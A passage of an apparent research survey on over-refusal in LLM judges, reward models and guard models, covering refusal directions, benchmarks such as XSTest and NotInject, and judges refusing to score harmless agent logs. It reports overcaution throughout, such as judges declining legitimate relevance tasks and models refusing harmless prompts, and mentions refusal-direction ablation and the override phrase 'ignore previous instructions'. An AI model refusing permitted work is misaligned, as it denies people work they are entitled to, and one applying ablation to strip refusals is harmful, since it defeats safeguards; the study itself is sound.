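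The exact percentages may not apply to other models. Only 8 of Qwen3.5-4B's 32 layers use standard attention, and most of the others use a different mechanism to move information between positions. Llama 2 uses standard attention in all its layers.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, also found a role for late layers, but in distinguishing the reasons for refusing. They used 213 sets of matched prompts to compare refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals on safety grounds. The two kinds of refusal shared much of their direction, most strongly between a quarter and halfway through the layers. Features specific to the reason, such as uncertainty or legality, became distinct only near the final layers. On this account, the refusal forms first and the specific reason for it forms later. That could help explain why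 a refusal triggered by a word comes with a moral or legal justification, but the study did not vary individual words.

### One direction or several

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) argue in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* that a fairly simple correction, removing a single direction from a model's hidden states, works for refusals of harmful requests but not for over-refusal. They first repeated an experiment published by Andy Arditi and colleagues in 2024. They computed the difference between the average hidden states for refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, then removed that direction from the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, this cut refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 20%, but refusals of harmless tasks only from 55% to 25%.

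The harmless tasks included translating sensitive text and labeling its sentiment. The model's hidden states clustered mainly by task, with refused cases close to answered cases of the same task. The direction from answered to refused cases also differed between tasks. The best single direction captured 80% of the per-task directions for refusals of harmful requests, but 47% for refusals of harmless ones.

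That gap was much smaller for Qwen2.5 7B (79% and 75%) and Gemma 3 4B (74% and 67%). The evidence that over-refusal depends on the task is therefore strong for Llama 3.1 and much weaker for the other two models.

The differences between tasks are easier to see in the model's behavior. Llama 3.1 refused 36.7% of harmless translation prompts, 27.7% of sentiment prompts and 24% of prompts asking for keywords. It refused 1.6% of prompts asking it to label parts of speech and none of the 30 prompts asking it to answer from a supplied text. Each task had between 30 and 645 prompts, so small differences mean little. Labeling sentiment resembles judging in that the model reads a text and returns a verdict. The refusal rate on that task suggests that asking a model to evaluate a text instead of acting on it does not prevent over-refusal.

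Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile the two views. They computed separate directions for 11 groups of prompts, including refusals on safety grounds, requests with missing information and harmless XSTest questions. The directions differed, some by almost a right angle, but adding any of them had nearly the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. The choice of direction mostly changed the form of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for more information.

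Refusals can therefore have different causes. Pushing a model along a direction shows that the direction can produce refusals, but not that ordinary refusals arise that way. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that one direction was enough to control safety refusals in two small models, and that several different directions worked about equally well. When the model was instructed to refuse everything, even five directions together did not reliably control refusal. A judge may refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a missing part of the log, and a correction aimed at the safety direction might not affect those refusals.

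### Directions that lower a judge's score

The findings above concern whether a model refuses or how it labels text, but a judge's main output is a score. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for internal directions that change that score. They had seven judges score answers from 1 to 10, then added cues that should not matter, such as a note that most reviewers liked or disliked the answer. Unfavorable cues lowered the average score by 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for Qwen3 14B, while favorable cues had little effect on average.

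For Llama 3.1 8B, notes such as "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful" lowered scores by 1.56 points on average, while changes in tone lowered them by 0.07. None of the seven kinds of cue was an alarming word used harmlessly. The closest was an attribution to a negatively viewed group, such as "provided by an extremist", which lowered scores by 0.94 points. But "extremist" here is a claim about the author, so this cue doesn't cleanly test the effect of the word itself.

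The researchers then compared hidden states with and without the cues in three open models. Each kind of bias shifted the hidden state in a characteristic direction. Adding that direction while the judge scored an unaltered answer reproduced the biased scores, and subtracting it from a biased case brought the score close to normal. Random directions of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. The direction for a different bias had less effect than the matching one but more than a random one, so the biases seem to affect the score through partly the same mechanism.

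These experiments show that an irrelevant phrase can lower a judge's score by changing the judge's hidden state. An alarming word could work the same way, but Xu and colleagues did not test one or compare their directions with the refusal direction.

### Whether the refusal direction also lowers scores

No published study appears to have tested whether the direction that causes refusals also lowers a judge's scores, but there are reasons to expect some connection. Alarming words change the hidden state just before the answer begins, which is also where Xu and colleagues found the directions for biased scores. Son and colleagues found that the direction shared by both kinds of refusal makes words such as "sorry" more likely and words such as "yes" and "sure" less likely. If a judge must say "yes" or "no" when asked whether an agent met its objective, this direction could make "yes" less likely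 even when the judge does not refuse.

The case is weaker for numerical scores, because those results don't link refusal to a 3 rather than a 9. Scores computed from probabilities are rescaled to exclude refusal words. A push toward refusal therefore lowers such a score only if it also moves probability from high numbers to low ones.

There is also evidence that recognizing harm and refusing are separate processes. According to *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models represent harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and refusal further on. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) also describes the two as apparently separable. A judge's score could therefore depend on recognizing harm without involving refusal. Such a judge might give "Killed process 4312" a low score while showing no sign of refusing, and training it to refuse less might not raise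 the score.

Researchers could test this with matched pairs. They would measure a judge's refusal direction, then add it while the judge scores "stopped process 4312" and subtract it while the judge scores "killed process 4312". If the direction affects scores, the "stopped" score should fall and the "killed" score should rise, and random directions of the same size should change the scores much less. Repeating the test with a harmfulness direction would help show whether the word lowers the score by triggering refusal or by making the action seem harmful to the judge.

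## How judges and reward models score harmless text that sounds violent

A model that answers requests well may score text badly, and vice versa. In tests from 2024, the best reward models preferred a helpful answer to a needless refusal about nine times in ten, while a few preferred the refusal more than half the time. In a 2026 comparison, models that screen text for harm wrongly flagged between 2% and 72% of harmless prompts with alarming wording, depending on the model. Few of these tests changed only the alarming word, so most measure how models treat alarming text as a whole. All of them cover models that score or label text, not agents trained on the scores.

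### Choosing between an answer and a refusal

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, turned XSTest into a scoring test as part of a larger benchmark called RewardBench. Each item consists of a question, a better response and a worse one. For a safe XSTest question, the better response answers and the worse one refuses. For an unsafe question, it is the other way round. The reward model scores each response separately and passes the item if

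r(question, better response) > r(question, worse response)

The result is the percentage of items passed, so a model that scored at random would get about 50%. RewardBench uses all 250 safe XSTest questions and 154 of the unsafe ones. The table gives the results for eight of the more than 80 models tested.

| Reward model | Safe questions: preferred the answer | Unsafe questions: preferred the refusal |
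|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | 87.2% | 100% |
| Starling-RM 34B | 93.6% | 97.4% |
| Tülu 2 70B | 90.4% | 85.7% |
| StableLM 2 12B | 56.8% | 91.6% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 41.6% | 80.5% |
| Ziya 7B | 90.4% | 61.0% |
| UltraRM 13B | 94.8% | 66.2% |
| Zephyr Gemma 7B | 92.4% | 51.3% |

Lambert and colleagues chose these eight models to illustrate three patterns: getting both parts mostly right, leaning toward refusals, and leaning toward answers. The table therefore doesn't show how common each pattern is. Qwen1.5 leans furthest toward refusals, scoring the refusal higher on 146 of the 250 safe questions.

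Qwen1.5, StableLM 2, Tülu 2 and Zephyr are chat models whose developers used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a chat model directly on pairs of better and worse responses. Researchers can still work out a reward from such a model by comparing the probability of a response after training with its probability under a reference model, usually the same model before that training:

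r(x, y) = β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on x

Here x is the question, y is the response, π is the trained model's probability, π_ref is the reference model's probability and β is a constant. The last term is the same for both responses to a question, so it cancels out. If training made refusals of alarming questions more probable, the formula gives those refusals a high reward. A chat model's over-refusal could therefore carry over into its scores, but it doesn't have to. Under the same formula, Tülu 2 and Zephyr scored the answer above the refusal for more than 90% of the safe questions.

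RewardBench also covers chat models prompted to judge between two responses. Llama 3 70B, the best open model of this kind overall, scored 69.2% on the safety section, compared with 92.2% for ArmoRM. That section mixes several kinds of question, so the total doesn't show whether Llama 3 leaned toward refusals or harmful answers.

A reward model that favors refusals might also rank an agent that gives up above one that kills process 4312 and frees the port. But RewardBench cannot show that the word "kill" would be responsible, because the alarming word is in the question, and both responses answer the same question. Qwen1.5 chose the refusal for 58.4% of the safe questions and 80.5% of the unsafe ones, which could reflect sensitivity to particular words or a general preference for refusals.

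### When the refusal is a long lecture

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes a similar test. Its safe part contains 157 XSTest prompts, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. GPT-4o wrote an answer and a refusal for each prompt. For the refusals, the researchers instructed it to be overcautious, refuse whenever it was unsure, and explain why.

Many of the refusals also moralize. One prompt asks how to bomb an enemy base in the shooting game Battlefield 3. The helpful response explains how to use jets and mortars. The refusal warns that such guidance "can be misinterpreted or lead to real-world harm", even in a game, and offers strategies that promote teamwork and fair play. A reward model that scores the refusal higher also rewards the moralizing.

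Each response comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and bold text. Comparing every version of the helpful answer with every version of the refusal gives nine comparisons per prompt. On the safe prompts, the share of comparisons in which a model preferred the helpful answer ranged from 38.5% for StableLM 2 to 93.1% for Skywork-Reward, which has 8 billion parameters. Skywork-Reward also preferred the refusal in 98.3% of comparisons on harmful prompts, so it did not simply favor answering every prompt. Nvidia's Nemotron, with 340 billion parameters, preferred the helpful answer in only 77.6% of comparisons on the safe prompts.

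StableLM 2 did worse here than on RewardBench, even when the two responses had the same style (38.2% versus 56.8%). Both tests take their prompts from XSTest, so the difference may lie in how the refusals were worded. A reward model might score a polite refusal with reasons and alternatives higher than a plain one. But the tests use different selections of prompts, and neither was designed to vary the wording of the refusals.

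Style had a large effect on some models. InternLM2 7B scored the helpful answer higher 94.9% of the time when that answer was more elaborate than the refusal, but 49% of the time when the refusal was more elaborate. StableLM 2 hardly changed, at 40.1% and 37.2%. InternLM2 seems to have scored many refusals higher because they were longer or better formatted, whereas StableLM 2 tended to score refusals higher whatever their style. Style could also affect how judges score agents' logs. If one agent kills the process and reports it in one line, and another does nothing and writes three paragraphs on responsible system administration, a judge might score the second log higher just because it is longer.

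Liu and colleagues also provide some evidence about where a preference for refusals comes from. They tested reward models built on the same 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model but trained on four different sets of preferences. For each set, they tested a classifier trained only to output a score and a chat model trained with DPO.

| Preference data | DPO: safe prompts, preferred the answer | DPO: harmful prompts, preferred the refusal | Classifier: safe prompts, preferred the answer | Classifier: harmful prompts, preferred the refusal |
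|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58.5% | 94.5% | 65.5% | 89.0% |
| StackExchange | 66.3% | 71.7% | 81.1% | 50.1% |
| Nectar | 74.0% | 73.7% | 61.6% | 84.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 90.0% | 34.5% | 66.0% | 47.3% |

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of human choices about which responses are more helpful or less harmful. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users who compare two chatbots' answers. With DPO, the model trained on HH-RLHF was reliable on harmful prompts but often preferred needless refusals, and the model trained on Chatbot Arena had the opposite problem. The trade-off was less consistent among the classifiers, and the one trained on Chatbot Arena did poorly on both harmful and harmless prompts.

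Developers who choose a reward model therefore also choose how much caution it rewards, whether or not they intend to. Skywork-Reward's results show that a model can do well on both kinds of prompt. All of these reward models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### Apologies and refusals that pass as safety

Safe responses often contain apologies because models apologize when they refuse, so a judge could learn to treat the apology itself as evidence of safety. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested this with eleven judges from five families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3.

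The researchers started with 4,606 responses to prompts about misinformation, self-harm and other sensitive subjects. They added the same opening to each one, "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this". For example, one response contained ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real, and the altered version had the apology followed by the same tweets. The judge had to decide which version was safer or declare a tie. A tie was correct because the apology removed nothing harmful.

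The researchers measured the net preference for the apology:

net preference = % of comparisons won with the apology − % won without it

They ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results to offset any bias toward the first or second response. Nine of the eleven judges favored the apology. The net preference was 97 points for GPT-4 Turbo, 83 for GPT-4o, 67 for Claude 3 Haiku and 39 for Mistral Large. Command R Plus was almost neutral at −2, and the smaller Command R preferred the version without the apology by 49 points.

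The effect was smaller in a second test, where the judges compared responses from two different chat models and the researchers added the apology to every response from one of them. This raised that model's win rate by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, by 13 with GPT-4o and by 1 with Mistral Large. The apology seems to have less influence when the judge finds a real difference between the responses. The order of the responses sometimes mattered more than the apology. With Claude 3 Haiku as the judge, swapping them changed the win rate by 29 points.

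This experiment changed only one phrase in the response, so it isolates the effect of a phrase better than RewardBench or RM-Bench does. However, it tested an apology that raises a score, not an alarming word that lowers one. The judges were also comparing safety, and a judge told to assess whether an agent completed its task might ignore an apology. Still, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges that agreed more with people were not necessarily less affected by irrelevant phrases, which is a reason not to rely on agreement with human labels alone.

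Refusals can also score well because they contain little for a judge to object to. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, had four small language models check 154 refusals for bias. Mistral 7B flagged only one as biased. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 14.3% of the refusals in one dataset and 8.8% in the other. The other two judges, both versions of Gemma 3, flagged most responses of any kind, so their verdicts on refusals mean little.

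Mistral's verdicts are understandable, since a polite "I can't assist with that" is not biased on its face. Part of the problem is the grading question. If a judge has to decide only whether an agent caused harm, an agent that does nothing will usually pass, even if it abandoned a harmless task. Llama did sometimes count the refusal itself as a harm, describing it as unequal service in 10 of the 17 cases it flagged, or about one in fifteen of all the refusals.

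### From word lists to language models

In the same study, Kashif and colleagues also ran the refusals through HurtLex, a list of hateful and offensive words. HurtLex flagged every refusal because of a single entry, "can". The program split "I can't" into "can" and "t" and then found "can" on the list. After the researchers removed that entry, HurtLex flagged 20.6% of the refusals in one dataset and 25.3% in the other. Nothing else had changed, so that entry certainly caused the difference. A word list cannot use context, though, and researchers cannot delete a single entry from a language model in the same way.

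In June 2020, YouTube blocked Antonio Radić's chess channel for "harmful and dangerous" content, then restored it within 24 hours. The company gave no specific reason, but Radić suspected that the phrase "black against white" had caused the block. The incident led to *Are Chess Discussions Racist?* (Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh, 2020), which ran two hate-speech classifiers on 681,995 comments from five YouTube chess channels. One classifier was trained on Twitter posts and the other on posts from a white supremacist forum.

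The researchers then read 1,000 of the comments that at least one classifier had flagged as hate speech. They found that 82.4% were harmless, 11.9% were hate speech, and the rest were unclear. One of the harmless comments described White's attack on Black as "brutal" and predicted that the black king would fall.

Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh suggest that words such as "black", "white", "attack" and "threat" may have triggered the classifiers, but they did not test this. No single common word seems to have been enough. The Twitter classifier flagged only 1.25% of the comments, and the other flagged 0.43%. People who discuss chess write "black" and "white" all the time, so a classifier that reacted to either word alone would have flagged far more. Combinations of words or the tone of a comment may have mattered. Replacing "White" and "Black" with the players' names and running the classifiers again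 would have measured the effect of the color words.

The 82.4% figure is the share of flagged comments that were harmless, so it doesn't measure how often harmless comments were flagged. The Twitter classifier flagged 1.25% of all comments, and in a separate sample of 100 that it flagged, 87 were false alarms, so it wrongly flagged about 1% of all comments. The study also predates the common use of chat models as judges, so it is better evidence of a long-standing weakness in classifiers than of how current judges score chess comments.

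Language models seem to have made similar mistakes when judging the safety of OR-Bench's prompts. The three models that voted were GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Cui and colleagues checked the labels by hand and found that the models could give the label "toxic" to a question about which stock trading methods are illegal. That does look like a mistake, because someone could ask the question in order to obey the law. The researchers attribute the label to the word "illegal", but they inferred this from reading examples and did not test a version without the word.

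Despite such mistakes, the three judges, deciding by majority vote, wrongly labeled fewer safe prompts as toxic than a human expert did (4% compared with 5.3%). They missed more toxic prompts, 16% compared with the expert's 8%. A single judge may do worse, because a majority vote can cancel out one judge's mistake.

Claude 3 Opus was too strict to include in the panel. It labeled as toxic many prompts that the other models labeled safe, including a request for "morally ambiguous but not necessarily illegal" ways to make money. It agreed with Llama 3 on 56% of prompts and with Gemini on 53%, whereas GPT-4 Turbo agreed with each of those two on more than 80%.

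A model's refusal rate is a poor guide to how it will label text. Claude 3 Opus, which judged too harshly, also refused most of the hard OR-Bench prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused nearly as many, yet it worked well enough as a judge to stay on the panel. The hard set included only prompts that the panel had accepted as safe, so Gemini probably refused many questions that it had itself labeled safe.

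### Guard models and trigger words

Developers often use a separate model, called a guard model, to label a chat model's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. Researchers also use guard models to score responses in safety tests. Some guard models look for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text to take control of the model that reads it. A typical attack includes the phrase "ignore previous instructions".

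The word "ignore" is also common in ordinary requests. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, give the example of a programmer who asks whether it is all right to ignore a warning in some code. ProtectAIv2, a leading guard model at the time, labeled the question an attack. To measure such errors, they built a test called NotInject. They first ranked words by how often they appeared in harmless text and in attacks, then compared the ranks:

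difference(w) = rank of w in harmless text − rank of w in attacks

A word ranked 5,000th in harmless text and 50th in attacks would have a rank difference of 4,950, making it a strong candidate for a trigger word. GPT-4o mini and three human raters removed words that had little to do with attacks, leaving 113. GPT-4o mini then wrote 339 harmless texts, split evenly among those with one, two and three trigger words. The researchers checked all the texts.

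The table compares false alarms on NotInject with false alarms on other harmless text. The last column gives the share of real attacks each model caught.

| Model | False alarms on other harmless text | False alarms on NotInject | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 73.2% | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 65.4% | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 43.4% | 48.6% |
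| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 39.0% | 23.6% | 31.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 28.3% |

Meta's PromptGuard has the most striking result, but it also flagged 73.2% of the other harmless texts, so most of its false alarms on NotInject may have little to do with trigger words. ProtectAIv2 is a better example of sensitivity to those words, because its false alarm rate tripled on NotInject. GPT-4o, the model in the table most like a typical judge, had a false alarm rate only four points higher on NotInject than on the other texts, and Llama 2 Chat had a lower rate on NotInject. These comparisons are approximate because the two sets of texts differ in more than their trigger words.

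Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, ran newer guard models on NotInject and found that Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian raised false alarms more often as the number of trigger words grew. Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, raised none. The increase is better evidence that trigger words cause false alarms than a single rate would be. But the texts with one, two and three trigger words are different texts, and a sentence that has to fit in three such words may also sound stranger.

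NotInject's words come from attacks on a model's instructions, so its results may not apply to words like "kill". Lek and colleagues also used PHTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as how to kill a mosquito. The false-alarm rate was 2% for the largest ShieldGemma model, 5% for Llama Guard 3, 12% for LLaDA-Guard, 20% for the largest Qwen3Guard and 23% for WildGuard. Granite Guardian's rate was 27% for the 5-billion-parameter version and 72% for the 2-billion-parameter version.

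The models with the fewest false alarms were not the best overall. On six other tests with both safe and unsafe text, the large ShieldGemma model averaged 35.7 out of 100 on a measure that combines false alarms and misses, while WildGuard averaged 84.8. ShieldGemma probably had few false alarms because it flagged little text of any kind. LLaDA-Guard had the best average, 84.9, and about half as many false alarms on PHTest as WildGuard.

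Lek and colleagues tested which part of a prompt affected the verdict by showing guard models XSTest questions a tenth at a time and recording the estimated probability that the text was unsafe. In most of the existing models, this probability often jumped from a low value to near certainty when an alarming fragment appeared. A jump alone doesn't prove a mistake, because the new words also change what the question asks for. In one question, however, the phrase "credit card details" dominated the verdict, and moving it elsewhere in the sentence could reverse the decision. That reversal is stronger evidence of a mistake, because the request stayed essentially the same.

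A related error is more relevant to judges of agents. A guard model's verdict on a response should depend on that response, with the user's prompt serving only as context. But Lek and colleagues found that features of the prompt changed the decision in about 30% of cases for WildGuard and several other models, and in 6% for LLaDA-Guard. Models that use separate templates for prompts and responses mostly avoided the problem. A judge with the same weakness might mark down a harmless action because the task description contained an alarming word, even if the log of the action did not.

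Li and Liu ran the most direct test of single words. They trained a guard model, then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token the model flagged revealed a bias toward that token. They then had GPT-4o mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing the flagged tokens, added these to the training data and retrained the model from scratch.

False alarms on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, while the share of attacks caught rose slightly, from 76% to 77.4%. This suggests that many of the false alarms occurred because the model had learned to associate particular words with the label "attack". However, the researchers produced the new training texts in much the same way as the texts in NotInject, so some of the improvement may have come from the model learning to recognize their style.

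## When the judge refuses to give a score

A refused score is easy to overlook because the program can receive the refusal as an ordinary reply. The most detailed evidence comes from JudgeSense and the Portuguese-language test by Menezes and colleagues. In both, judges scored text, but none of it described harmless actions by an agent.

### What the program receives

A call to a judge can end in a verdict, a refusal or a reply that the program cannot read. A refusal can come from the model, which writes it as ordinary text, or from a safety filter that the provider runs alongside the model. The table shows what a program might receive when it asks one of Anthropic's models to score the agent that ran `kill 4312`.

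| Outcome | Text of the reply | Stop reason |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Score: 9 | `end_turn` |
| Refusal written by the model | I can't help to evaluate acts of killing. | `end_turn` |
| Refusal from the provider's filter | Empty or cut off | `refusal` |
| Unreadable reply | The agent freed the port without causing damage. | `end_turn` |

The stop reason is a label for why the text ended. In Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, `end_turn` means the model finished normally. A written refusal has the same label as a verdict, so a program can recognize the refusal only from its text. A filter refusal has its own label and usually includes a policy area, such as "cyber".

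Programs can still miss filter refusals because these don't arrive as errors. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, they come with the code for a successful request and appear as "succeeded" in a batch. The filter can also stop a reply partway through. If the judge had already written "The agent killed process 4312", a program looking for the first number would again record 4312 as the score. Claude models also sometimes return an empty reply with the label `end_turn`, so an empty reply doesn't prove that there was a refusal.

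Other providers use different labels. OpenAI's *chat streaming* documentation lists `content_filter` for text that a filter removed, but a written refusal looks like a normal answer there too. In a 2024 example from OpenAI's developer forum, *The refusal in the API is always null*, GPT-4o mini apologized and declined, but the label was `stop` and the field reserved for refusals was empty. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the filter on a Gemini judge returned only an empty string. The study recorded these cases as blocked judgments with no verdict.

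It helps to know where a refusal came from, because a better grading prompt may not affect a separate filter. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 15 deliberately harmful biology requests to 19 models. The four Claude models refused every time, and all of those refusals came from a filter. The models were answering requests rather than judging agent actions, but several recent models that could serve as judges have such filters, including Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*.

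The rules for combining verdicts can hide a refusal as well. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) used a judge to decide whether customer-service agents had succeeded. It called the judge twice per conversation, counted an unreadable reply as a fail and counted a split decision as a pass. Under these rules, two written refusals would mark a successful agent as failed. One refusal and one pass would count as a pass, so the refusal would not show in the results.

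### Refusals among 25 judges

Bellibatlu and colleagues built JudgeSense to test whether a judge gives the same verdict when the grading instruction is worded differently. It has 880 items in four tasks:

- deciding whether a statement is accurate
- rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5
- choosing the more relevant of two passages
- choosing the better of two responses

Each item comes with two instructions that ask for the same thing, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" A judge may also change its mind when nothing has changed, so the researchers repeated calls with identical wording and computed

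effect of rewording = agreement between the two wordings − agreement between identical calls

On average, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points for the coherence ratings and by between 3.4 and 5.7 points for the other tasks. These averages exclude judges that disagreed with themselves too often on a task. Much of the larger drop for coherence comes from its five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to change its answer. Reducing the ratings to "high" and "low" shrank the drop to 7.4 points.

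All the refusals occurred in the relevance task, whose passages come from TREC-COVID, a collection of medical research on COVID-19. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 24.7% of the calls and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5 received the same prompts and refused none. The other 22 judges also refused none.

However, JudgeSense counts a refusal only if the provider labels it as one. If a model wrote "I can't compare these passages" as ordinary text, the reply would count as unreadable. The zeros therefore don't show that the other judges never refused. Qwen3 8B, for example, gave unreadable replies to 8.2% of the relevance calls, and some of those could have been written refusals.

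Sonnet's 1,000 calls on this task produced 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 unreadable replies. These counts give a refusal rate of 24.9%, slightly above the published 24.7%. Sonnet's format failure rate was 22.4% of the calls it did not refuse. Counting refusals as unreadable too would make the rate 41.7% of all calls.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also define a refusal discordance rate, which measures how often rewording the instruction changed whether the judge answered at all:

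refusal discordance rate = pairs with exactly one refusal ÷ all pairs

A pair is one item under two wordings, and the rate is the share of pairs for which the judge refuses only one wording. If a judge refuses both wordings for 20 of 100 pairs and only one wording for another 5, the rate is 5%. A judge that refuses everything has a rate of zero, so the rate can be interpreted only alongside the overall refusal rate.

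Sonnet's discordance rate, calculated from the published counts, is 2.2%. Its 249 refusals fell in 130 of the 500 pairs, so it refused both wordings in 119 pairs and only one wording in 11 pairs. Because the wording of the instruction seldom determined whether Sonnet answered, the refusals were probably caused by something in the query or the passages. The wording did have a large effect on whether the program could read the reply. It could not read 32.7% of replies under one set of wordings and 12.2% under the other.

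The filter may have reacted to passages about a dangerous virus. JudgeSense reworded only the instructions, not the passages, so its results don't show which words, if any, caused the refusals.

### Two safety items that never got a score

Menezes and colleagues tested six Portuguese-language models on MT-Bench-PT, a set of questions in nine categories, and used a Claude judge to rate each response from 1 to 10. For two of the six safety questions, every call to the judge ended with the stop reason `refusal`, whichever model had written the response. The question itself was apparently enough to cause the refusal, so a model could not earn a score even by responding safely.

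The reports didn't show that each average covered only four items, so a reader would have assumed six. The researchers have since added the number of items and a count of the judge's refusals.

With only six items, the two missing scores matter a lot. The researchers' own model averaged 9.00 on the four scored items, and a rival, Tucano2-qwen, averaged 9.75. Over all six items, the researchers' model would have averaged 6.33 if both missing scores had been 1, and 9.33 if both had been 10. For Tucano2-qwen the range is 6.83 to 9.83, so the missing scores could easily have reversed the order.

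A larger test, with 218 harmful requests, put the two models in the opposite order. The researchers' model refused 97.2% of the requests and Tucano2-qwen refused 70.6%. Both results can be right, because that test counted refusals while the judge rated the quality of each response. But the average from four items is much weaker evidence about safety.

### Why missing scores bias an average

A judge's refusals usually depend on what the text is about, and an agent may be better or worse at that kind of task. Dropping the refused items can therefore push the agent's average score up or down. If the refusals were random, dropping them would only make the average less precise.

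Suppose an agent completes ten tasks. Six involve renaming files, and each deserves an 8. The other four involve killing processes. The agent carelessly killed more processes than it needed to, so each of these tasks deserves a 4. The correct average is (6 × 8 + 4 × 4) / 10 = 6.4. If the judge refuses to score three of the four logs about killing processes, and the program drops them, the average rises to (6 × 8 + 1 × 4) / 7 = 7.4, although the agent's work hasn't changed.

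In general,

average of scored items − average of all items = q · (S − R)

where q is the share of items refused, S is the average of the scored items and R is the average that the refused items would have received. In the example, q is 0.3, S is about 7.4 and R is 4, so the error is about 1.0. The error can also go the other way. If the agent had earned a 10 on each of the four process tasks, dropping three of them would have lowered its average from 8.8 to 8.3.

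Entering a zero for each refusal would give the careless agent an average of 5.2, which is too low. A safer approach is to report the range of possible averages, as in the calculation for MT-Bench-PT. Here the range is 5.5 to 8.2, which is wide but includes the correct average.

Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated such a range for Sonnet on the relevance task. Its agreement between wordings could be anywhere from 48.6% to 74.6%, depending on what it would have decided in the 130 affected pairs. They also checked whether the three Claude judges' results differed because each had answered different items. When they used only the 187 of 250 items that all three had answered under both wordings, the estimates moved by less than 0.01. Using the same items makes the comparison between judges fairer, but it cannot show what Sonnet would have decided about the passages it refused.

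Scores can also go missing in a pattern when the judge hasn't refused. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had five judges score 1,200 responses from AI coaches for dental hygiene students. Each response needed seven scores. One judge, Gemma 4 31B, was missing only 1.6% of its scores, but the gaps affected 10.4% of the responses and were more common with longer prompts. Running the missing items again produced the same gaps. The researchers attribute them to replies that the program could not read.

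With agents, which scores are missing may also depend on what each agent did. In the Portuguese test, every model lost the same two items, so the models could at least be compared on the other four. But an agent largely determines what its log contains. An agent that frees the port leaves "killed process 4312" in its log, while one that gives up does not. If the judge refuses only the first log, the successful agent loses its score for that task and the other keeps its score. When the scores are used as rewards, a missing score can also affect what the agent learns.

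Dropping refusals can even hide a trigger word's effect in a test designed to measure it. Suppose a researcher compares scores for "stopped process 4312" and "killed process 4312" and leaves out every pair with a missing score. This excludes the pairs where "killed" made the judge refuse, which are the pairs where the word had its strongest effect.

### Violent interviews, story puzzles and agent logs

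Models also refuse to label violent text that researchers have good reason to study. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) used language models to find themes in interviews with survivors of firearm violence. On average, the models refused 44% of the requests, most often citing descriptions that were too graphic. Explicit language and African American English also led to refusals, and one racial slur almost guaranteed a refusal even though the speakers were not using it as an insult.

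The refusals removed much of the interview material on the survivors' sexual behavior and on the violence, both of which the researchers wanted to study, so the missing material was not a random sample. This is some of the closest evidence that particular words can stop a model from labeling legitimate text. However, the study did not compare versions of an interview with and without those words, and the models were identifying themes, not scoring actions.

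Filters can block fiction too. *EnigmaForge* (2026) tested models on puzzles that hide the question in a story. A filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts with Claude Fable 5.1. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 that got through, so its score would be nearly perfect if the blocked attempts were excluded but at most 2.3% if they counted as failures. Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 puzzles when they were presented formally but accepted some written as prose. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not have this problem. The models were solving puzzles rather than judging solutions, and the results do not identify which parts of the text caused the blocks.

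No published study appears to have measured how often judges refuse to score harmless agent logs or game text. The refusals in *GlobeBench* involved similar computer text, but the models were simulating an environment rather than judging. JudgeSense and the Portuguese test used texts about COVID-19 or sensitive requests, so they cannot show that a judge would refuse a log because it contains "kill".

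## What happens when the judged actions come from games and computer tasks

Language-model judges have rewarded agents for killing monsters in the dungeon game NetHack, and the agents learned to fight. The grading prompts listed killing monsters as progress, so these results mainly show how judges behave when they are given the goal. In recent benchmarks of computer tasks, agents often fail to complete harmless work that looks risky. There is much less evidence on whether judges mark such work down when an agent completes it.

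### How Motif turns game messages into rewards

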